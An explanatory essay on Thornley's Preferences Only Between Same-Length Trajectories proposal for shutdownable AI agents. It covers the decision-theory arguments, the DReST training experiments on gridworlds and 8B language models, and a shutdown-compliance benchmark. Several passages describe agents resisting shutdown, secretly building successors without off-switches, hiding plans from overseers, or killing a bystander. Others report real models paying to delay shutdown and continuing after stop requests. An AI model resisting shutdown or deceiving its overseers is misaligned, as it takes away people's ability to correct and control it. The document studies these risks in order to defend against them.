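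The agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length make it useful, and the gaps in its preferences between trajectories of different lengths should make it safe. POST doesn't specify which trajectories of a given length the agent should prefer. Thornley uses a paperclip-maker as the test case because POST is a safeguard for developers who have tried and failed to give an agent the right goals. Developers would train in the gaps with a reward function that gives less reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length. But the gaps alone don't guarantee that the agent allows shutdown. The argument also needs several other conditions, most of which Thornley expects competent agents to meet by default.

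### Why the agent doesn't toss a coin

If resisting shutdown leads to a long life and allowing it leads to a short one, it seems an agent satisfying POST would choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, and so would sometimes resist.

Thornley replies that an agent in the real world never gets to choose its length outright. People might manage to shut it down however hard it resists, and they might leave it running even if it doesn't resist. Its options look more like this:

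- Resist: shutdown at step 1 with probability 0.01, and at step 2 with probability 0.99.
- Allow: shutdown at step 1 with probability 0.99, and at step 2 with probability 0.01.

Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities are very different. By this definition, Resist and Allow are same-length lotteries, so POST permits a preference between them.

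Thornley argues that a competent agent's choices always take this form. Suppose an agent gave zero probability to some length l after a certain action. If it updates on evidence e in the standard way, then P(l | e) = P(e | l)P(l)/P(e), which stays at zero whatever the evidence. The agent would go on ruling out l even if God announced that l would be its length. It might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if its length is l and gain nothing otherwise. This argument concerns the agent's beliefs rather than its desires. It is also an idealisation, because a real system might round a tiny probability down to zero, and it could then choose at random whether to resist.

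For every other kind of pair, the agent should lack a preference. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries, or POSL. Developers could train agents to satisfy it directly, but it also follows from POST and three further conditions:

- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y.
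- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a cycle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent has any preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, then it prefers one option to another whenever the first turns out better in nearly every state of the world and worse in none.

When two lotteries have no lengths in common, POST means that the agent doesn't prefer any trajectory of one to any trajectory of the other. By Negative Dominance, it therefore has no preference between the lotteries. Partly overlapping lotteries take more work. Imagine an agent that wants to make money, and six options whose results depend on which of three equally likely states the world is in:

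| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short life | $3, short life | $3, short life |
| B | $2, short life | $2, short life | $5, long life |
| C | $1, short life | $4, long life | $4, long life |
| D | $3, long life | $3, long life | $3, long life |
| E | $5, short life | $2, long life | $2, long life |
| F | $4, short life | $4, short life | $1, long life |

In this simplified example, two states out of three count as "nearly every state". Option A is better than B in states 1 and 2, and the agent can't rank them in state 3 because the lengths differ. In the same way, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, E beats F, and F beats A, each in two states. If the agent had any preference between partly overlapping lotteries, Non-Arbitrariness would therefore give it cyclic preferences, which Acyclicity forbids. Tables with more states give the same result for stricter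 readings of "nearly every". Non-Arbitrariness is the least obvious of the three conditions, since an agent could have a few scattered preferences that fit no general rule. Training for POSL directly would avoid relying on this condition.

### Not paying to change the odds

An agent that has no preference between long and short lives might still spend resources on changing its chances of each. Thornley rules this out with a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice cream shop gives each customer a free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. You have no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel, and the person behind the counter offers to bias it towards one of your choice for a dollar. Thornley claims that you will reliably refuse, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have preferential gaps between them.

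Formally, let X = p₁X₁ + … + pₙXₙ and Y = q₁Y₁ + … + qₙYₙ, where every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between any two of the Xs, likes each Xᵢ at least as much as the matching Yᵢ, and prefers at least one Xᵢ to its Yᵢ. Then the agent prefers X to Y. In the ice cream shop, the Xs are the free flavours, the Ys are the same flavours when you have a dollar less, and the change from the ps to the qs is the bias in the wheel.

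Someone who breaks this condition behaves oddly. Suppose the shop let you choose a flavour directly on Mondays but made everyone use the wheel on Tuesdays. You would be willing to leave the choice to the wheel on Monday, yet you would pay to influence the wheel on Tuesday. Thornley also expects ordinary training to discourage such behaviour. If a barista hands out one of two identical coffees at random, an agent that bribes the barista to give it the right-hand cup wastes its user's money and will get less reward.

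The comparison with coffee is imperfect because users who don't care which cup arrives may well care how long an agent keeps working. An agent that satisfies POST chooses between lengths at random because its developers want it to be safe, but a user who only looks at results might reward it for giving up a little to keep running and finish the job. Still, some early evidence supports Thornley's prediction. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, found that training two small language models to choose between lengths at random also reduced, but did not eliminate, their tendency to sacrifice the quality of their work to delay shutdown.

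The next condition, Neutrality, follows from POSL and the ban on costly shifts. Take two same-length lotteries X and Y, and divide each of them by length, so that Xᵢ is what X yields if the agent's life turns out to have the i-th possible length. The Xs all have different lengths, so by POSL the agent lacks a preference between them. The ban on costly shifts then gives:

- Neutrality: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y conditional on every possible length, and prefers X conditional on at least one, it reliably chooses X.

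In other words, the agent never pays a cost just to shift probability from one length to another.

### The paperclip-maker lets people shut it down

Suppose that the paperclip-maker realises that people want to shut it down. It can allow this, or it can spend some effort on resisting, which costs it one paperclip at the first step but makes it much more likely to reach the second:

| Action | If shutdown comes after one step | If shutdown comes after two steps | Expected total |
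|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 1 + 2 = 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 0 + 2 = 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected number of paperclips resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from Resist and 1.2 from Allow. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. If its life lasts one step, Allow gives it 1 paperclip and Resist gives it none. If its life lasts two steps, Allow gives it 3 and Resist gives it 2. Allow is better either way, so the neutral agent reliably chooses it.

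Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either the state will jail you or it won't, and you would be better off with the money in both cases, so you shouldn't pay. This overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether or not you come back to a smashed windshield, you would rather have kept the $10. But you should still pay, because paying makes that much less likely to happen.

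Thornley replies that these arguments fail only because the people in them care about which outcome they get. The driver would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. The paperclip-maker doesn't prefer ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩, because these lives have different lengths, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But this reply doesn't help people who want what the agent produces. If the second step yielded 2,000 paperclips instead of 2, the neutral agent would still choose Allow, even though the expected total would be only 201 under Allow and 1,800 under Resist. Thorstad points out that there is no limit to how much performance such an agent can lose when a longer life would let it do more good.

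Extending the result from this example to shutdown in general requires two more conditions. Maximality, which covers longer menus, requires that the agent never choose an option if it prefers another available one, and that it pick at random among the rest. Resisting Shutdown is Costly requires the agent's situation to be such that, for every available way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good conditional on every possible length and better conditional on at least one. Neutrality then implies that the agent prefers that way of allowing shutdown, and Maximality implies that it never resists.

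Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown always takes at least a little time, energy or computing power, which the agent could nearly always have used to get more of what it wants. The same reasoning suggests that a neutral agent won't try to cause its own shutdown, because that takes resources too. Any loss, however small, is enough to stop a neutral agent from resisting, whereas an expected utility maximiser allows shutdown only if it would lose more by resisting than it would gain.

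### Can such an agent still invest?

An agent that never trades anything for a longer life might seem unable to plan ahead. Thornley tests this with an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance:

- Exploit adds $1 at the first step and nothing at the second.
- Invest adds nothing at the first step and $3 at the second.

Whichever option the agent chooses, there is a 1% chance that it shuts down before the second step. Exploit is better if the agent's life is short, and Invest is better if it is long. Neutrality doesn't apply because neither option is at least as good at both lengths of life, so the agent needs a way to weigh a loss at one length against a gain at the other.

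Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences between lotteries of any single length satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. This is consistent with POST, and it means that for each length l there is a utility function u_l. These functions don't yet share a scale. Thornley sets one with a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, using two lotteries:

- Early: ⟨1, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩, with equal probability.
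- Late: ⟨0, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩, with equal probability.

If the agent is indifferent between Early and Late, an extra dollar in a short life has the same utility as an extra dollar in a long one. Developers can create this indifference by training the agent to choose between the two at random. They also have to train it to reliably choose whichever option they improve, since otherwise the random choice might reflect a gap in its preferences.

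With a common scale in place, Thornley derives a stronger condition:

- Neutrality+: if X and Y are same-length lotteries over finitely many lengths, and Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l), the agent reliably chooses X.

Here X_l is what X yields given length l, and the sums run over all possible lengths. Exploit yields $1 in the short life and $1 in the long life, for a score of 2. Invest yields $0 and $3, for a score of 3, so the agent invests.

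The example also shows how the proof works. The proof uses a lottery M, with equal chances of a short life worth $0 and a long life worth $2.50. Invest is just as good as M in the short life and better in the long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to M. Moving $1.25 from the long life to the short one gives a new lottery, M′, which is worth $1.25 at either length. Because a dollar counts the same in both lives, the agent is indifferent between M and M′. But M′ is better than Exploit at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers M′ to Exploit. By transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit. When there are more than two lengths, the proof repeats the shift as often as necessary, and a weak form of independence keeps the agent indifferent at each step.

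The score doesn't include the probabilities of shutdown. Thornley compares a neutral+ agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for the future, but wouldn't spend anything on staying alive. The agent doesn't have to believe anything false, though. It can know that it could delay its shutdown, and still not care. Thornley sees this as an advantage over proposals to convince an agent that shutdown is impossible, because an agent deceived in this way might discover the truth.

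The drawback of ignoring the probabilities is that the agent would choose Invest even if it had a 99% chance of shutting down before the money arrived. Developers can adjust for this by changing the scale so that a dollar in the short life counts more than twice as much as a dollar in the long one, which makes the agent choose Exploit. This adjustment isn't possible with Armstrong's indifferent agents, because they always act as if shutdown will never come. But developers have to set the scale in training, and a neutral+ agent that later learns it will probably shut down tonight won't change its plans.

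The agent can also protect itself from accidents. "Shutdown" here means receiving a particular signal, so a robot destroyed by a car hasn't shut down in this sense, and its life can count as being the same length as one in which it survives. In another of Thornley's examples, a rubbish-collecting robot knows that the signal will come at step 5. It waits a step for the traffic to clear before crossing a busy road, because it is then sure to collect 3 units of utility. If it crossed immediately, it would have a 50% chance of collecting 4 units and a 50% chance of collecting none, for an expected utility of 2.

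Neutrality+ ranks any two same-length lotteries with different scores, and the agent is indifferent when the scores are equal. So if competent agents only ever face same-length lotteries, their preferences are complete over every choice they meet in deployment. The gaps appear only in choices between different lengths, which developers can set up in training. They matter because they lead the agent to ignore the odds of each length later on, provided it hasn't closed the gaps by then. An inspector who tested a deployed agent only on realistic choices might never see it break completeness.

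### Why it has to be reckless

A neutral agent can take terrible risks, much like a person who thought they couldn't affect their chance of dying. In Thornley's example, the money-making agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns a further $100 if it survives to the next step. It has a 99% chance of surviving if it works but only a 1% chance if it steals, because people will probably shut it down. Working has an expected return of about $100 and stealing about $3. But the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns it an extra dollar whether or not it survives.

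In an earlier version of the proposal, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), Thornley argues that an agent must be like this to allow shutdown. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down because they dislike what it is doing. It can focus on its work and earn $2, or earn only $1 and use the rest of its effort to disable the shutdown button. If the chances of survival are the same as before, disabling the button produces the same lottery over money as honest work did, and focusing produces the same lottery as theft. An agent that cares only about money must treat the two cases alike, so if it is prudent enough not to steal, it will disable the button.

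Thornley proposes shutting the agent down after the theft and retraining it so that it also cares about not stealing. If this lowers the value of the theft from 2 to 0, honest work is better at both lengths. The agent still has no reason to disable the button, because doing so isn't theft. Developers could therefore correct the agent's goals over many attempts, as long as they got POST right on the first one. This works for ordinary misbehaviour, where people can notice the damage and undo it. It wouldn't help if the first reckless act were catastrophic, and the prospect of being shut down afterwards won't deter a neutral agent from such an act.

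### When resisting costs nothing

The guarantee that the agent won't resist shutdown doesn't hold when resisting requires no sacrifice. Thornley considers a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Nobody can press the button any more, and the agent gave up nothing by building there. But it wasn't trying to protect itself, and it would have left the button alone if it had been elsewhere. Thornley suggests installing several independent ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This is a standard engineering precaution, and it should work as long as nothing else gives the agent a reason to remove them all.

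The case is harder when the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose the paperclip-maker thinks that if it resists and is still running at the second step, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips then instead of 2. Resisting now yields 0 paperclips in the short life and 10 in the long one, while allowing shutdown still yields 1 and 3. Neutrality doesn't rule out either option. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, the scores under Neutrality+ are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, so the agent resists.

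Thornley has several replies. Surviving without having resisted would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent carry on, and an agent is probably less certain about people's intentions than about its own abilities. Surviving after a feeble attempt at resistance would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one, so an agent that reasons this way would choose the feeble attempt. In Thornley's example, this raises its chance of reaching the second step from 0.1 to only 0.1001. People could also discourage resistance, for instance by promising not to trade with agents that resist. Even a patchy trained aversion to resisting would discourage it further.

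The point about feeble attempts assumes that resistance rarely works when it takes little effort. This is plausible for a weak system facing alert supervisors, but a very capable agent might have an option that takes little effort and still works. A commenter on *Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* worries more generally that the agent's behaviour depends on what it expects in situations that will almost never occur, such as one in which it has done something outrageous and people still haven't shut it down. Neutrality+ gives such a situation the same weight as any other. Thornley expects the agent to conclude that these people must be cooperative. The commenter thinks what the agent would conclude is very unclear, and developers can't easily check, because the situation will never come up in training.

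### People who are in the way

An agent can harm people without trying to resist shutdown. If someone is standing where the paperclip-maker wants to build its factory, removing that person might increase its output no matter how long it runs before shutdown, and Neutrality gives it no reason not to. But the agent won't use resources to hide the attempt just to avoid being shut down, so people should have a chance to notice and stop it.

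Secrecy may have other uses, however. If people could block the plan while leaving the agent switched on, the agent would do better, given some particular time of shutdown, by hiding the plan from them. The same commenter argues that once the agent assumes a particular time of shutdown, tricking people and hiding things from them will often be a good option, and that avoiding shutdown would then be a side effect. Hiding the plan could help even if people who discovered it would probably shut the agent down, because the agent also considers the case in which they discovered the plan and left the agent on, and in that case they might well be fighting the agent.

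Another commenter describes an agent that can choose, at a certain point in its task, to end or to continue for ten more steps. Training rewards it for varying its choice. The best strategy is to pick a length at random at the start and then plan carefully for that length. Suppose a bystander near the controls sometimes presses one of the buttons at random. The bystander could ruin the plan, so the agent kills them. A fully neutral agent would not give up anything to do this if the bystander affected only its length, because killing them would not leave it better off at any length. This agent has instead learned to choose a length at random and then defend it. Its developers would see the random choices that POST requires but not get the neutrality that those choices are supposed to bring.

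### Arranging resistance in advance

Even an agent that never resists shutdown itself might arrange beforehand for something else to resist for it. This is a version of the problem of managing the news, which also affects Armstrong's agents. Thornley imagines a money-making agent about to see the result of a coin toss. It will have $2 by the end of the second step either way. If the toss goes badly, it will earn nothing at the third step and then shut down. If the toss goes well, it will probably shut down before the third step, but if it doesn't, it will earn another $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will protect it from shutdown only if the toss goes well.

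The agent gets $2 in the shorter life with or without the robot. In the longer life, the agent is more likely to have won the toss if it builds the robot, which raises its expected total from $2.50 to about $3.33. A neutral agent will therefore build the robot if it is free. If the agent had to wait until after the toss, any cost would stop it from resisting. This preference reversal also breaks the independence axiom.

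Thornley's defence is again that building robots takes resources. At a cost of $1, the agent's expected total falls to $1 in the shorter life and about $2.33 in the longer one, so it doesn't build the robot. But a small cost isn't enough here, because if dollars count equally at both lengths of life, the agent will build the robot whenever it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that the agent would choose the cheapest method, which would probably be visible to people, who could then shut the agent down.

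### Building other agents

The examples so far include only what an agent achieves before it shuts down. But an agent that cares about the total number of paperclips ever made has a reason to build a successor that will keep making them after it shuts down. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, covers such successors, but Neutrality concerns only the agent's own shutdown.

The first commenter on *Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* uses this to construct a counterexample. A neutral paperclip-maker called Clippy is deciding whether to build a successor openly or in secret. The successor will pursue paperclips at all costs and won't have a shutdown button. If people find out about it, they will shut Clippy down and fight the successor. Clippy doesn't care about its own shutdown. But even in the cases where it survives long enough to finish, it does better if people don't know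 about the successor, because then they can't prepare to fight it. Clippy therefore has reason to spend resources on secrecy to do better in those cases, and Neutrality doesn't forbid it. The commenter presents this as a worst case, meant to show that the guarantee can fail and probably fails in other cases too.

Thornley replied that if Clippy builds the successor openly and people don't shut it down, that is good news for Clippy, because they are probably more cooperative than it had thought. It may therefore have less to fear from being open. In the later paper, Thornley also argues that agents will find it much easier to make safe successors than dangerous ones. An agent can copy itself as easily as it can copy a file, and the copies will be neutral too. To make a capable successor that isn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, and it would then itself face the problem of getting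 a new agent to do what it wants. People could watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

These replies make the danger less likely but don't eliminate it. Training a new agent gets easier as agents get better at AI research, and an agent might not need to train anything if it can obtain a capable system that someone else built without POST. In a later comment, Thornley concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee here, and that an agent would create subagents if doing so looked good enough at each possible length.

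The 2024 post suggests training agents not to care about what happens after their own shutdown. Successors that resist shutdown and successors that allow it behave differently only once people want to shut them down. By then the original agent will probably be off too, so it would have little reason to prefer a successor that resists. But developers would have to instil this lack of concern, and a preference for building only corrigible successors, as goals in their own right. Thornley thinks POST would make this easier, because an agent that doesn't mind an early shutdown has less reason to fake these goals during training, but still lists the problem as unsolved.

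## Can such preferences be trained, and at what cost?

The case for POST assumes that developers can train an agent to reliably pick the best life of each length while picking between lengths at random. Ordinary training works against random choice between lengths. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the results of an agent's choices, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring choices more likely. Suppose the best short life earns a reward of 2 and the best long life earns 3. An agent that chooses the long life with probability p has an expected reward of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so it does best by always choosing the long life (p = 1). If both lives earned the same reward, every value of p would do equally well, and the agent would still have no incentive to randomise.

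In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proposed Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward function that gives the agent this incentive.

### How DReST rewards a coin toss

The DReST experiments used gridworlds, small grids of squares that contain walls, coins and a button. The agent moves one square at a time and shuts down after a fixed number of steps, but it gets extra steps if it presses the button. Under DReST, the agent goes through the same grid many times. Each run is called a mini-episode, and the series is called a meta-episode.

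The agent gets less reward for choosing a length that it has already chosen in the series, which encourages it to vary its choices. But it can't remember the earlier runs, and every run looks the same to it, so it can't take turns between the lengths. It can only vary its choices by making them at random.

In the i-th run, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m),

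where:

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.
- N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in this one.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- m is the greatest total value of coins that the agent could collect in a life of the length it chose.

Dividing by m makes a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out equally valuable. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen this length by now if it had spread its choices evenly. The multiplier is therefore below 1 for a length the agent has overused and above 1 for one it has neglected.

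In a series of two runs with two available lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects every coin it can reach gets a reward of 1 in the first run whichever length it chooses, because N = 0 and i = 1. In the second run, the reward is 0.9^(1 − 1/2) ≈ 0.949 for repeating the first length and 0.9^(0 − 1/2) ≈ 1.054 for switching.

| Policy | First run | Second run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
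| Always choose the same length | 1 | 0.949 | 1.949 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 1 | 0.5 × 0.949 + 0.5 × 1.054 = 1.001 | 2.001 |
| Take turns | 1 | 1.054 | 2.054 |

Alternating between the long life and the short one would earn the most reward, so the agent must not remember its earlier choices. Without that memory, its best policy is to choose each with equal probability. If it chooses the long life with probability p, its chance of repeating its previous choice is p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p = 1/2.

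The difference is small after two runs but grows quickly. The first experiments used series of 64 runs. In the last run, an agent that had always chosen the same length would earn only 0.9^31.5, or about 4%, of the full reward for choosing it again. If it switched in that run instead, it would earn nearly 28 times the full reward. Rewards this large make training unstable. Thornley and colleagues tried 40 combinations of λ and series length and found that short series and high values of λ gave too little incentive to randomise, while long series and low values made the agents worse at collecting coins.

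They also prove that for any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward chooses every length with equal probability and does as well as possible within each. It does as well as possible within each length because the multiplier is always positive, so collecting more coins always increases the reward. To show that the probabilities must be equal, the proof starts with a policy that favours one length over another. Evening out the two probabilities in the last run, then in the last two, and so on back to the first, raises the expected reward at each step. The intermediate policies differ between runs, so an agent without memory couldn't follow them, but it can follow the final one, which is the same in every run.

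### Measuring the two halves of POST

Thornley and colleagues measure how well an agent satisfies POST with two scores, written in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. If P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l, then

NEUTRALITY = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

This score is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice, a standard measure of randomness. With two lengths available, it is 1 for a 50–50 split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. It doesn't measure whether the agent meets the Neutrality condition, which requires that an agent never give something up to change the odds of different lengths. An agent could score 1 by choosing evenly between lengths when the choice is free, and still give something up to delay its shutdown when it can only influence the odds. Thornley's argument that POST leads to Neutrality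 needs further conditions, so experiments have to test for Neutrality separately.

The other score covers performance within each length:

USEFULNESS = Σ P(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l).

Here E(C | l) is the expected value of the coins the agent collects in a life of length l, and max E(C | l) is the highest expected value that any policy could achieve in a life of that length. Both count coins collected later for slightly less. In the main gridworld of the first study, the agent has four steps, or eight if it presses the button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in the short life and 3 in the long one. If we ignore the discount for delay, an agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 3 scores 1 on USEFULNESS and 0 on NEUTRALITY. An agent that presses half the time and takes the best coin either way scores 1 on both, even though it collects only 2.5 on average.

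### The first gridworlds

The first study used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action directly. The standard versions of many other algorithms can't learn to choose at random, because they estimate the value of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. The agents used a table with an entry for every situation they could meet in the grid, rather than a neural network.

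Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents whose reward was the value of the coins they collected. After 131,072 runs each, the default agents had an average NEUTRALITY of 0.199, which corresponds to pressing the button about 97% of the time. The DReST agents averaged 0.995. Their USEFULNESS was 0.900, slightly below the default agents' 0.936, and they took about as long to learn. Each DReST run trains both qualities, because its reward depends on both the coins collected and the length of the run.

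Eight further gridworlds gave similar results. In one, the agent could collect a coin of the same value in a short life or a long one. The default agents settled on the short life, while the DReST agents kept randomising. In another, the best coin was so far away that neither group learned to reach it, but the DReST agents still chose evenly between lengths. In a third, the choice of length was spread over many moves. The DReST agents didn't choose with equal probability at every square, but the overall split between lengths was still close to even.

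DReST requires an estimate of m, the best possible performance at each length, and nobody will know this exactly for an agent doing complex real-world work. Thornley and colleagues therefore removed the division by m and trained agents in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. As long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89–11 between the two lengths. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough. They argue that the case against giving something up to change the odds also holds for an agent with a lopsided split.

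These agents also show the ice cream customer's pattern, but only when results from different grids are combined. In one grid, DReST agents reliably preferred a long life with a coin worth 2 to a long life with a coin worth 1, and chose at random between the better long life and a short life with a coin worth 1. In another grid, they chose at random between that short life and the worse long life. A single agent that did all this would have a preferential gap, but each grid had its own separately trained agents, so no agent faced all three choices.

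### Agents in grids they have never seen

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained each agent on many grids and tested it on new ones. They used neural networks and two common algorithms, PPO and A2C. Both algorithms train a second component, the critic, to predict how much reward the agent will get. DReST might confuse the critic, because the same action in the same situation earns more or less depending on earlier runs that the critic can't see. DReST also spends many runs on each grid, which leaves less time for different grids, so the agents might memorise the training grids.

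The researchers used 976 grids for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. Many were rotations and reflections of the same designs, but the researchers divided the larger designs among these sets before copying them, so no test grid was a rotated version of a training grid. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, and each series had 32 runs.

On the test grids, the DReST agents scored 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C) on NEUTRALITY, and about 0.74 on USEFULNESS with either algorithm. An agent that scored 0.75 on NEUTRALITY on every grid would choose one length almost 80% of the time. An agent could also average 0.75 by choosing evenly on most grids and always picking the same length on the rest, and it would then have strong preferences about its length in some situations.

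The default agents were more useful on the training grids, but the DReST agents were more useful on the test grids, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that an agent that has to vary its choices is less likely to memorise particular routes, much as other kinds of added randomness help neural networks generalise. The DReST agents overtook the default agents on the test grids within the first 10 million steps, so the repeated runs didn't slow down their training.

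### Language models that can pay to stay on

The team then moved from grids to text, fine-tuning two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts covering 40 kinds of task. Each prompt offered the best and worst short lives and the best and worst long lives, so a model satisfying POST would split its choices between the best short life and the best long life and avoid the other two. The training again used 32 runs per prompt. Withholding earlier choices from a language model is easy because its only input is the prompt.

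The first test used 500 new prompts in the same format, about kinds of task not seen in training. The second used 500 prompts with a new structure, which resembles the paperclip-maker's choice between Allow and Resist. The model could leave the odds of an early shutdown unchanged, or it could accept a lower score at each possible length of life to make a longer life more likely. The second option always raised its expected score overall. A model that maximised its expected score would therefore choose it, and a model that satisfied Neutrality never would. The training prompts contained no gambles, so the second test examined whether POST leads to Neutrality in practice.

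| Result on test prompts | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long life | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| NEUTRALITY | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| USEFULNESS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

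Both models learned POST almost perfectly, and both became about half as likely to pay. Randomness alone doesn't explain the drop, because a model that had merely learned to answer at random would have moved towards a 0.5 probability of paying. Qwen started above 0.5 and fell well below it, while Llama started below 0.5 and fell further.

Still, Neutrality requires a probability of zero. By the strict behavioural definition, a model that pays 30% of the time has no preference between paying and not paying. The result's practical meaning depends on how developers turn the model's probabilities into choices. If the model always gives its likeliest answer, it will almost never pay, but it will also stop randomising between lengths, because it will always pick whichever is slightly more likely on a given prompt. If it samples from its probabilities, it keeps the randomness that POST requires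 but still pays in roughly a quarter of cases.

The team ran three control tests of 200 prompts each to find out what the models had learned. A neutral model should influence shutdown when doing so raises the score at every length, have no preference when it doesn't affect the score at any length, and decline when it lowers both the overall score and the score at each length. Qwen roughly followed this pattern, though it only weakly avoided influencing shutdown in the third test. Some of the cases where it still gave up score to influence shutdown on the main test may therefore come from difficulty comparing the numbers, not from a remaining preference for running longer.

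Llama overgeneralised and was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would have improved its score at every length. It seems to have learned something closer to "leave the shutdown time alone" than to Neutrality. Thornley had hoped to avoid relying on this kind of specific aversion, though it may sound safer. The aversion could also make the model less useful, because it might turn down a better way of doing its job that happened to delay its shutdown.

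In an earlier version of the experiment, the choice was more like real resistance because the prompts said explicitly that the model could influence a human overseer to make a longer life more likely. DReST training reduced how often a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, tried to do so from 91% to 47%. That is still almost half the time, and training that only made the model's answers more random might produce a similar rate.

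### What the tests leave out

A multiple-choice prompt gives the model the options, the scores and the odds of shutdown, whereas an agent at work has to notice for itself that an action would affect its shutdown and estimate what it would lose. The experimenters also read the probabilities of the labelled answers directly from the models, so the models didn't have to reason through the problem or carry out a plan. The format has other hazards. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, note that when language models write multiple-choice questions, they tend to put the correct answer in one particular position, often C. They also report that models do badly when asked to draw numbers from a given distribution. Given these tendencies, the near-even splits after DReST training are impressive, but the models only had to divide their probability between two letters.

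Both models are also small, with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, and neither is capable enough to resist shutdown in a way that matters. Developers normally train a model in several stages, and none of these experiments tested whether the randomness would survive a later stage. They also did not compare POST with other safety conditions. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good goals, because trainers can always observe the length of a life and reward it accurately, while they may misjudge whether complicated work was what people wanted. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

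*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, provides a more realistic test using records of AI agents doing long programming tasks. It cuts each record off at some point, adds a shutdown request such as "Stop now, please", and gives the agent a way to check whether the message came from a trusted operator. The 63,000 tests covered seven recent models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and used two programming benchmarks and a set of real conversations with developers.

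The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% in the developers' conversations. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In most of the benchmark failures, the agent issued its next command without refusing the request. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said they were continuing so that they could finish the task first. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking requests, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from zero to 23%.

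These are commercial and open-weight models that weren't trained with DReST. A natural next step would be to run the same test on a model before and after DReST training, and Cullen and colleagues already plan to use Terminal-Bench. The test might not give the result they want, though, because Neutrality stops an agent from giving something up to avoid a shutdown that someone else carries out. In ShutdownMod, the agent has to end its own run when asked, and typing the next command instead doesn't obviously make it worse off at any run length. An agent could satisfy Neutrality and still need separate training to stop on request.

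### Is the safety tax worth paying?

A safety tax is the performance developers give up to make a system safer. Thornley and colleagues report that the "shutdownability tax" in their gridworld is small, meaning that DReST agents learn to collect coins effectively about as quickly as default agents. Thorstad argues that the real tax is high and that USEFULNESS conceals it.

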